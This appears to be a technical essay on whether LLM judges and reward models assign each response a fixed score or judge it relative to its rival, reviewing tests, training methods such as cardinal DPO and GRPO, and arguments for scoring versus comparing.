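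Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest pairs the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Brocai and Becker were studying which judges rank texts well, but the same reasoning applies to testing whether a model follows a single score. A cycle among three nearly equal responses is almost no evidence either way, since random choices would often produce one.

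The pairs that are furthest apart aren't ideal for a swap test either, because log-odds are hard to measure when one response wins nearly every time. Pairs in which one response wins 70% to 90% of the time are probably the best compromise.

The rate of full cycles rounded to 0.0% for every judge on both datasets. A cycle counted only if all three verdicts stayed the same when the texts in each pair were shown in the opposite order. If a judge were consistent on 80% of pairs, about half of the triples could show a cycle. The lack of cycles is therefore decent evidence that these judges ranked the texts on something close to a single scale. But they judged the reading passages on one quality, ease of understanding, whereas a chatbot's responses might differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else.

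### Comparing ratings with verdicts

A judge can also rate two responses separately and then compare them directly. If both judgments come from the same underlying score, the higher-rated response should usually win the comparison.

Wang and colleagues had models rate responses on a five-point scale and also compare them directly, using 10,800 pairs. The ratings conflicted with the direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. Those figures include pairs where the ratings were equal but the comparison produced a winner. A judge can prefer one of two equally rated responses without contradicting its ratings, because responses worth 4.4 and 3.6 would both get a 4.

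To reduce this problem, the researchers had the judge use a 100-point scale and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability. The conflict rate dropped to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o, so rounding explains part of the conflict, but not most of it.

The remaining conflicts could be noise, as they could for Bansal and colleagues' human annotators. One can check whether they disappear when the two ratings are far apart. If they don't, the judge's pairwise verdicts don't come from the scores it gives when rating responses one at a time. They could still come from a different set of fixed scores. For example, a judge might weigh accuracy heavily when rating and clarity heavily when comparing, but use the same weights for every pair. So a conflict between the two formats isn't by itself evidence that a response's value depends on what it is compared with.

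Yagubyan describes a related "paradox", in which judges pick winners although their ratings of the two responses hardly differ. On a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge rated one model's responses significantly higher across all questions. But that significance test lets a win on one question cancel a loss on another. Each response had 50 ratings, which typically varied by about 0.6, so the standard error of a gap on one question is about 0.12, a third of GPT-4.1-mini's average gap. Many of the small gaps were therefore probably real, and a judge can consistently pick a slightly better response without contradicting its ratings.

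### Editing one feature

Another test is to change something about a response that shouldn't affect the judgment, and see whether the judgment changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, and recorded which one each of four open-weight judges preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored each response alone.

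| Judge | Flips in direct comparison | Flips with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The gap is at least 23 percentage points for every judge, and model size has no consistent effect on it. The gap is good evidence that style has more influence on direct comparisons, but it doesn't show that a response's value depends on its opponent. If a judge always adds 0.8 to the score of an assertive response, the bonus reverses all the pairs in which the other response led by less than 0.8, and only those. The flip rate then depends on how many pairs in the dataset are that close, and one fixed score per response explains every flip.

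A second experiment had a clearer standard of quality. Tripathi and colleagues simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs and the words to include. They told the judges to consider only whether a response followed these instructions. When two responses both followed every instruction and differed only in style, judges scoring them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing them directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%. When one response broke one or two instructions but sounded more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while separate scores barely changed.

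The judges were therefore ignoring their instructions when they compared responses, which is a real fault. But the high rate of identical scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scale ran from 1 to 7 and two responses that do everything right can both get full marks.

Distinguishing between the readings requires comparing the edited response against several opponents. If the model gives each response a single score, the edit should shift the log-odds by the same amount against all of them. This is the opponent-swap test, with the edited response as A′. The comparison should also include a neutral paraphrase, since rewriting a response might improve it in ways unrelated to assertiveness.

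An edit test can fail even on a scalar model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe which features of a response raise a scalar reward model's score. They checked each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. With their best explainer's descriptions of the reward model FsfairX, adding the feature had the expected effect 65% of the time, removing it did 59% of the time, and both edits worked 48% of the time.

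A scalar model scores each response without the other as input, so comparison can't have caused those failures. The description may have been wrong, the edit may have changed something else, or the feature may have helped one response and not the other, as a bulleted list might improve a recipe but spoil a love poem. It makes sense to run any of these tests on a scalar model first, treating its score differences as log-odds, because any misfit there comes from the test.

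### What verdicts on pairs can't show

The tests so far can rule out a single fixed score for each response. They can't distinguish several fixed scores per response from a value that depends on the other response in the pair, and a short proof shows that no test using only pairs can separate the two.

Let $s(A,B)$ be a judge's log-odds of A over B for a given prompt, averaged over both orders, so that $s(B,A)=-s(A,B)$. The function $s$ is otherwise unconstrained and can produce cycles.

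For the first account of the judge, let $D(A)$ be a complete description of A, such as its full text written as a list of numbers. This list doesn't depend on B. Let the fixed rule for comparing two lists be

$$F\big(D(A),D(B)\big)=s(A,B)$$

For the second account, let A's value next to B be half of A's log-odds against B:

$$V_B(A)=\tfrac12\,s(A,B),\qquad V_A(B)=\tfrac12\,s(B,A)$$

Then $V_B(A)-V_A(B)=s(A,B)$, so both accounts give the same probability for every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. More verdicts make the estimate of $s$ more precise, but they cannot favor either account.

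The single score escapes this problem because it restricts $s$. It requires $s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)$, which some judges' log-odds satisfy and others' don't.

The proof relies on a list as long as the text and a rule of unlimited complexity. A tester can set stricter limits, for example by requiring a model to give each response four numbers, learn a simple rule from some of the pairs, and predict the results against new opponents. If the predictions are accurate, four numbers per response are enough in practice. The test assumes that the judge's real method is simple, and it doesn't show whether the rival changed anything. Even a very short formula can be interpreted either way, as Seshadri and colleagues' model showed.

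The numbers are more convincing if they come from somewhere other than the comparisons. A judge could mark each response alone for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the tester could look for one rule that predicts the direct comparisons from those marks. This assumes the judge would give the same marks with both responses in view. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) instead estimates named feature scores for each item from a judge's pairwise verdicts and the reasons it gives for them. But because that method adds the features into a single number to get the overall verdict, it can show what a judge rewards but not whether predicting the judge's verdicts requires more than one score per response.

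### Adding a third option

Showing more than two responses at once provides evidence that pairs can't. If A and B have fixed scores and the choice follows the standard formula, adding C doesn't change the odds of A being chosen over B. A rule that compares only A's and B's marks makes the same prediction, however many marks there are.

Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama-3 models rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D, sensibly listing A and B in the same order both times. When A and B were listed first, replacing C with D reversed how the model ranked A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion one. When C or D was listed first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model would reverse A and B if it ranked the same three responses twice.

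Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, handled the noise much more carefully. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial decision model. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. One task is to identify which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has.

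Jev's task differs from a reward model's because one of its options is correct and each is a few words long, whereas a reward model evaluates whole responses that could all be good or all be bad. The results don't show that reward models behave the same way, but the design would work for any judge that returns probabilities for a list of responses.

For each text, A was the correct label and B was the strongest wrong one. The researchers measured the log-odds of A over B with only those two options, then again with a third. They varied the order and ran every set twice. Noise alone would make the log-odds move, so they estimated the real shift from

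$$(\text{real shift})^2\approx\text{average of}\left[(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}\right]$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the measured shift, $n_3$ is the difference between two runs with three options, and $n_2$ is the difference between two runs with two options. Each difference contains the noise of both runs, so half its square estimates the noise variance of one run.

The table gives the results for the two main datasets. A positive direction means that the extra option helped the correct label.

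| Added option | Typical size of the shift | Average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated topic | 0.20 and 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same topic | 0.20 and 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31 and 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 and 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 and 0.43 | +0.36 |

The paraphrase result resembles the "feline" example. If Jev had treated the paraphrase as a separate option with its own fixed score, the correct label's probability would have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49. It fell only to 0.64, because most of the paraphrase's probability came from the wrong label it reworded. A mixture of fixed rankings could also produce this result.

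The unrelated label provides stronger evidence because it received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more. In a mixture of fixed rankings, a new option can only take choices away from the others. Taking 0.1 percentage points from a label that had 10% would change its log-odds by about 0.01. A mixture therefore can't plausibly account for the shift, so Jev's evaluation of an option must depend on the other options listed.

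Rajput and colleagues also tested a model that scores each option separately. Its log-odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03, which suggests the method doesn't create large shifts by itself. The log-odds of a small language model that had all the options in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option nearly eliminated its dependence on the other options, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. When Jev saw all the options together, the shifts rarely changed its top choice. Adding one option other than a paraphrase changed that choice for 5% to 6% of the bank messages.

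For judges that return only a choice, the best third option is a decoy. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*Instructed to Bias*, 2023) gave older language models a choice between a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. They then added a third product that was clearly worse than one of the two (the target) but not clearly worse than the other. They tested each of the two original products as the target.

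Testing a decoy for each product was important. With a decoy for the cheap product, Flan-T5 chose the cheap product 20 percentage points more often, which looks like a decoy effect. But with a decoy for the expensive product, it chose the expensive product 18 points less often. It moved towards the cheap product either way, so the decoy's resemblance to the target wasn't the reason. Its choices still depended on the options available, since no mixture of fixed rankings can raise a product's share when another is added. To test responses the same way, a tester could add a botched copy of A in one version and a botched copy of B in the other.

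A third-option test has two limits. It can't be run on the many pairwise models that accept only two responses. Its result also may not apply to pairs, because a judge that changes its evaluation when it sees three responses doesn't necessarily do so when it sees two.

### Looking inside the model

For open-weight models, researchers can look for a value that the model computes before it makes the comparison. Most language models read from left to right, so the model's internal state at the end of the first response depends only on the instructions, the prompt and that response, not on the second response.

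The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the model's internal activations. A full test would first use a probe to estimate response A's value before the model processes response B, then reverse the order to estimate B's value. The difference between the two values should predict the verdict, including when A is compared with responses not used to train the probe. The tester would then alter A's value inside the model and check that the log-odds shift by the same amount against every opposing response.

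*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse in such work: that information can be read from a model's activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. The paper presents evidence for the first two and leaves the third open.

Their main test used pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. So the judges often contained information about the better answer that their verdicts didn't reflect. But these probes read activations from the point where the judge gives its verdict,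 after it has seen both responses, so they can't show whether the judge first valued each response separately.

Single responses contain much of the information needed to compare them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trained probes on the activations of judges rating one response at a time. On pairwise benchmarks, the probes matched or beat the baselines. A pairwise judge could therefore do well by scoring each response alone and comparing the scores, but it might still use another method.

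The closest thing to the full test is an experiment on choices between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Adding this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from the other's controlled which task the model chose, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. We would expect this result if the model attached a value to each option and then compared the values.

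Changing the activations for only one task worked less well. Pushing a task's value down could reliably make the model reject it, but pushing the value up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. A model that subtracted one value from the other should respond equally to both changes, unless the edits have uneven effects on the value. Choosing a task is different from judging a response, so the experiment would need to be repeated on judges, comparing each response with several others.

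### The tests compared

| Test | One number per response | Several numbers and a fixed rule | Comparison-dependent value | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the opponent | A's advantage over A′ is the same against every opponent | The advantage may vary | The advantage may vary | Pooled annotators, too few verdicts, opponents that nearly always lose |
| Repeat a triple | The cycle sum is zero | Any sum is possible | Any sum is possible | Run-to-run noise, answer order, near-ties, pooled annotators |
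| Compare ratings with verdicts | The higher-rated response wins, if both formats use the same score | One rule predicts the winner from separate marks | Separate ratings may predict the wrong winner | Coarse scales, different standards in the two formats |
| Edit an irrelevant feature | The log-odds shift equally against every opponent | The shift may vary | The shift may vary | Edits that change something else, datasets with many close pairs |
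| Add a third option | The odds of A to B don't change | The odds don't change if the rule uses only A and B | The odds may change | Near-copies, mixed rankings, list position, noise |
| Look inside the model | One value, present before the comparison, determines the verdict | Several such values determine it | The values that determine it change with the rival | Information that the model contains but doesn't use |

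## The case for scoring each response on its own

Tests can show whether a model scores each response separately or whether the competing response affects the score, but not which of these developers should want. Four arguments for separate scores are based on trade-offs between prompts, the needs of training, the nature of correctness, and the standards an assistant should meet. These arguments support different kinds of score.

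### Trade-offs between prompts

Training can improve a language model's answers to some prompts while making its answers to others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

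Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on only two prompts, one asking for the safe dose of a painkiller and the other for a thank-you note.

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Comparison | Payment for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | correct | dangerously high | Model 1 wins | $20.00 |
| Thank-you note | plain | slightly more graceful | Model 2 wins | $0.10 |
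| Both together | | | 1–1 tie | Model 1 leads by $19.90 |

Whitfill and Slocum prove that more comparisons of this kind can't break the tie. Suppose two developers both prefer the correct dose and the graceful note, but one runs a pharmacy and wants Model 1, while the other sells greeting cards and wants Model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons has to give them the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

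The argument has three premises:

1. Training has to trade better answers on some prompts for worse answers on others.
2. Making these trades well requires knowing how much each improvement is worth, on a scale that all prompts share.
3. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt show only which response is better.

It follows that developers need cardinal feedback. Getting from there to a score for each response takes another theorem. Suppose a developer can rank all possible language models without cycles or gaps, and the ranking satisfies two technical conditions called continuity and independence. Whitfill and Slocum prove that some function $r$ then reproduces the ranking:

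$$\text{value of model }\pi=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The value $r$ is intrinsic because it depends only on the prompt and the response. But the theorem assumes that the developer's preferences contain no cycles, which is partly what is in dispute. Adding up prompts separately also cannot represent preferences about how answers fit together, such as those of a developer who accepts American or British spelling but wants the same one everywhere.

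Each prompt's scores can still be shifted by their own constant without changing how the models rank, because every model answers every prompt and the constant adds the same amount to every model's total. Only the gaps between scores have to be comparable across prompts.

The best objection is that the theorem covers only comparisons within a prompt. With the cross-prompt comparisons that Sun and colleagues propose, an annotator could say whether correcting the dose matters more than polishing the note, which would settle the two-model case without any numbers. But with thousands of prompts, a developer also needs to know whether one large improvement outweighs fifty small ones. Annotators could answer that by comparing whole bundles of improvements, but if each response had its own score, the developer could add up the improvements instead.

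### Does willingness to pay measure quality?

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics to measure how much better one response is than another. They hired five labelers to judge more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, the labeler picked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In some versions, labelers used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of dollars. The labelers reported that entering an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner.

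If $w$ is the payment for moving from $y$ to $y'$, training minimizes

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

Cardinal DPO (CDPO) applies this loss directly to the language model. A response's score is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

The most convincing experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, labelers liked the model CDPO favored at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. So payments for single improvements helped predict judgments of whole models. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

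In a second experiment, the gaps between a reward model's scores replaced the payments, and CDPO's responses received 50% more reward on average than DPO's. This shows that CDPO makes good use of accurate amounts, but not that people can supply them. The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
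| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO is less accurate on style and more accurate where more is at stake. But both methods are close to chance on ordinary pairs, and with a stronger drift penalty both ranked only 34% of them correctly. Whitfill and Slocum report significance tests only for the three-prompt experiment.

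Even accurate payments would measure something other than quality. A labeler without children may pay little to correct an error in a child's medicine dose, and a labeler who misses the error will pay nothing. A payment also combines how much better the response is with how much the prompt matters. This is useful for weighing prompts against each other, but a brilliant limerick can receive a smaller payment than a barely adequate answer about medicine.

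The labelers' payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which such payments were fairly similar to real ones. To put labelers on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's payments by their standard deviation. This corrects for differences in wealth between labelers, but it would also shrink a real difference in importance if one labeler happened to get mostly medical questions and another mostly thank-you notes.

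The payments are also comparative, because labelers see both responses when they enter the amounts. If someone would pay $3 to move from A to B, $3 to move from B to C and only $4 to move from A to C, no set of individual scores can match all three. The argument from trade-offs therefore supports recording the size of a preference more strongly than it supports judging responses alone, since a pairwise model could predict payments too.

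Many annotators already record how strongly they prefer one response to another, which is an easier way to measure how much better it is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these grades as ordered categories and fits a statistical model to them. The model's predictions came within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test because a neighboring grade counts as correct. Grades also don't show how differences in quality compare across prompts, since "much better" can describe both a corrected dose and a much nicer note.

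### Whether the sizes survive training

Even good cardinal scores may not help if the training algorithm discards their scale. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, samples several responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the two dose answers score $0 and $20, and the two thank-you notes score $0 and $0.10. Standardizing the scores within each prompt turns both pairs into rewards of −1 and +1, so the $20 improvement has no more effect on training than the ten-cent one. A developer who wants the benefit of payments has to change the standardization as well.

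*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards even more information. It replaces the rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. On summarization and chat tasks, the method reached GRPO's final reward in fewer training steps, and an LLM judge preferred its responses at most stages of training. Choi, Saha and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at ordering responses than at measuring the gaps between them. But with eight responses per prompt, the average squared reward is 1.7 times as large as GRPO's, so part of the speed may come from larger updates. Their reward model also learned its gaps from comparisons, so the result can't show how well gaps learned from payments would work.

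In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a study of image generation, training on full reward scores did better on all five measures than training only on which image was best. But keeping only the best image also discards the order of the others, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the gaps between scores.

### Something to maximize

Another argument for scores is that training makes some quantity as large as possible. If preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another, so there may be no best response to aim for. But in any finite set of scored responses, at least one has the highest score. A developer who needs a definite target should therefore use scores.

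The Nash equilibrium described earlier does give training a target even when preferences form a cycle. But Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, barring exact ties, this equilibrium requires the language model to choose at random unless one response beats all the others.

Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

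| Method, without a drift penalty | What the language model returns |
|---|---|
| Scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison | B, although 65% prefer A |
| Nash equilibrium | A half the time, B 20%, C 30% |
| Least exploitable single response | A, although 60% prefer C |

When the equilibrium is a mixture of responses, two people who ask the same question can get contrary advice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes this as undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) interprets the mixture more favorably, as a record of a disagreement that the votes leave unresolved. But a user who gets only one response can't see that disagreement.

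Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that can avoid the randomness. One policy, the Leader, writes a response, and another, the Follower, reads it and tries to write one that people prefer. Without a drift penalty, the Leader can always return the response that does best against its toughest rival, which is A in the example. In their experiments, the Leader did about as well as a policy trained towards the Nash equilibrium, and the Follower beat that policy. They also argue that Nash training can have trouble converging because each policy must adapt to an opponent that keeps changing.

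A more serious problem is that win rates hide rare but severe failures. Suppose a model writes slightly better prose than its rival in 99 of 100 answers and gives dangerous advice in the remaining one. It wins 99% of the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and reports better safety with no significant drop in ordinary win rate. But a response can't do worse than lose every comparison, so even this measure can't show how dangerous a losing response is. Bradley–Terry scores have much the same defect, because they also come from wins and losses.

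The equilibrium can serve people better even when each of them scores responses separately. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every user has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for each response and makes noisy comparisons based on it. The paper measures a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. The parameter $\beta$ describes how sharply users distinguish responses. If $\beta$ is 10, a user picks a response whose utility is 0.1 higher about 73% of the time. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least 5 at this $\beta$.

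For large $\beta$, the equilibrium's distortion is about $\beta/2$, which matches the theoretical limit. The distortion of fitted scores is at least about $\beta$ and can grow exponentially if the language model must also stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases and may be rare in practice, but they mean developers can't assume that one fitted score is the best way to serve people who each have their own fixed scores.

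Training could maximize a response's average win rate against a fixed panel of other responses, just as a sports league can rank teams by wins. The score doesn't have to measure something intrinsic to the response.

### Correctness and how far it reaches

A proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before it, whatever other proof it is compared with. Similarly, whether a date is right or a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the alternatives. An evaluator that calls a proof valid when comparing it with one proof and invalid when comparing it with another must therefore be wrong at least once.

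This argument is hard to fault where it applies. Tripathi and colleagues found that style sways direct comparisons more than separate scores, which gives the argument some practical support. But correctness is only part of what makes a response good, and the argument may not apply to tone, length and taste.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, treat these matters differently. Their system checks each response alone for correctness, word limits and formatting, wherever a program or a known answer can settle the question. For subjective qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, an LLM judge first lists the important differences between two responses. It then writes criteria for that pair, gives each criterion a weight $w_k$, and records a verdict $v_k$ between −2 and 2. The overall preference is

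$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_kv_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the first response is slightly clearer (+1) but much less original (−2), and clarity has a weight of 3 while originality has a weight of 1. The first response wins narrowly, with a score of (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/4 = 0.25. If it were compared with a different response, the judge might not assess originality at all.

Jia and colleagues report that the system beat strong scalar models on four reward-model benchmarks and improved training when it replaced a scalar model. It differs from those models in several ways, including its written principles and untrained judge, so the results don't show that subjective qualities require comparison.

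Annotators can judge some seemingly comparative qualities, such as length, from a single response. A response that takes 500 words to say what needs 100 is too long even if nobody has written the shorter version. The annotator is comparing it with what someone could have written, which depends on the prompt and not on which other response the annotator happens to see. Tone can often be judged this way too, since a joke in reply to news of a death is inappropriate whatever the alternative.

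Responses that are a matter of taste are harder to score on their own. An annotator may have no idea how funny a joke is until they hear a funnier one. If a user will see only one joke, we could define its funniness as how much a given audience would laugh on hearing it alone. That value depends on the audience but not on other jokes, though comparing jokes may still be the easiest way to estimate it.

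Correctness is also a stronger argument for marking each criterion separately than for giving a single total. A developer who knows that one response is accurate and another is brief still has to decide how much brevity should count. A rubric, which lists criteria and their weights, makes that choice explicit. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge decide whether a response meets each criterion, then combines the results into one reward. The paper notes that these labels determine which of two responses has the higher rubric score, whereas a pairwise verdict doesn't show which criteria either response met.

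Labeling each response separately on each criterion gives more information about the rubric than a verdict on which response is better. A response that is accurate and clear beats one that is only clear, but the verdict alone doesn't show whether the difference was in accuracy or in something else, such as brevity. The separate labels don't necessarily show which response a person would choose, because the person may care about something the rubric omits. Jia and colleagues also object that adding up separate rubric scores requires consistent calibration across prompts and criteria and makes open-ended responses harder to tell apart.

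### Standards for an assistant

The last argument is that if a standard applies to each response separately, an evaluator should score each response separately. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and treats the annotators' choices as evidence about standards such as harmlessness. It argues that the target should be the standards suited to an AI system's role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant.

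This changes how a developer should treat disagreement among annotators. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is good evidence of what they would enjoy but doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories. Similarly, if most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, their majority verdict on harmfulness is wrong. On this view, when votes form a preference cycle, the developer should find out whether annotators made mistakes, applied different standards, or faced a choice that the standard leaves open before deciding whether to train the language model to reproduce the cycle.

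But people also disagree about standards. Tan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate them, and that agreeing on a limited set of norms is more feasible than combining everyone's preferences. This moves much of the disagreement to an earlier stage, where people can argue about it openly. It doesn't guarantee that they will agree, or that a judge will apply the agreed standard correctly.

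The argument also gives only limited support to a single score. Tan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh one value against another, such as buying groceries or solving math homework. They doubt that one number can represent values across every context, and suggest that separate models could score separate values, with weights that change with the context. They also think a good assistant should recognize that some options are incomparable. For example, it should help a user choosing between two careers understand the choice without pretending to know which is better. Giving each career a single score would either rank one above the other or make them exactly equal.

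A standard can be comparative. For example, "submit the best entry" can't be applied without the other entries, while "give the correct dose" applies to one response at a time. The rule "don't use more words than necessary" is in between, but it still counts as intrinsic because you can tell whether it is met from the prompt and the response alone. Jia and colleagues' system is more comparative, since it writes new criteria for each pair. Its general principles stay fixed, but the criteria that apply to a response depend on the other response in the pair, much as Temkin describes.

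The right standard for an assistant depends on what the user will receive. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a painkiller needs a safe answer, and a dangerous one isn't acceptable just because it is better than another dangerous one. Someone who asks for the best of three draft speeches wants a comparison, but the assistant's reply can still meet or fail a fixed standard, which is to identify the best draft.

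## The case for relying on comparisons

The arguments for comparisons are based on what people and language models can judge well, not on what makes a response good. They are reasons to collect comparisons, but a developer who accepts them can still use those comparisons to estimate a score for each response.

### Fewer mistakes

The argument from reliability has three premises:

1. Developers learn from noisy judgments, so a less noisy format is more useful.
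2. People make fewer mistakes when they choose between two items than when they score each one.
3. The drop in noise makes up for the lost detail, since a choice records only a winner and two scores also record a gap.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare items than when they score them. It used seven tasks, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Some participants gave a number for every item, such as a person's age or the distance between two cities. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the one in each pair with the larger number. The researchers then turned the first group's numbers into choices, counting a tie as half an error, so they could mark both groups the same way.

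| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
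| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results had no correct answer, so their figures show how often participants' choices disagreed.

Participants who compared two items made fewer errors in all seven tasks than participants who scored each item. This suggests that people don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads and picking the higher score. If they did, both groups would have made about the same number of errors, and asking for scores would lose no accuracy. Differences in how strictly people score can't explain the gap, because the researchers only compared numbers from the same participant. Comparing was also faster, partly because one choice covers two items. But the advantage in errors was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing.

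To work out when lower noise makes up for the lost detail, Shah and colleagues assume that each of $d$ items has one true quality. People make $n$ judgments, spread evenly over the items or the pairs. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons. With enough judgments, the best method's average squared error per item, in the worst case, is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: at most } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

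Here $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$, where $B$ limits how far any item's quality can lie from the average and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Both errors shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so the better format depends on the noise, not on how many judgments a developer collects. Since $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4, the formula guarantees that comparisons have the smaller error only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. The bound is loose, so comparisons may still have the smaller error with much more noise than that. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

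Their calculation treats each comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference between two fixed scores. It therefore supports using comparisons to measure each response's own quality, but gives no reason to think that quality depends on which response it is compared with.

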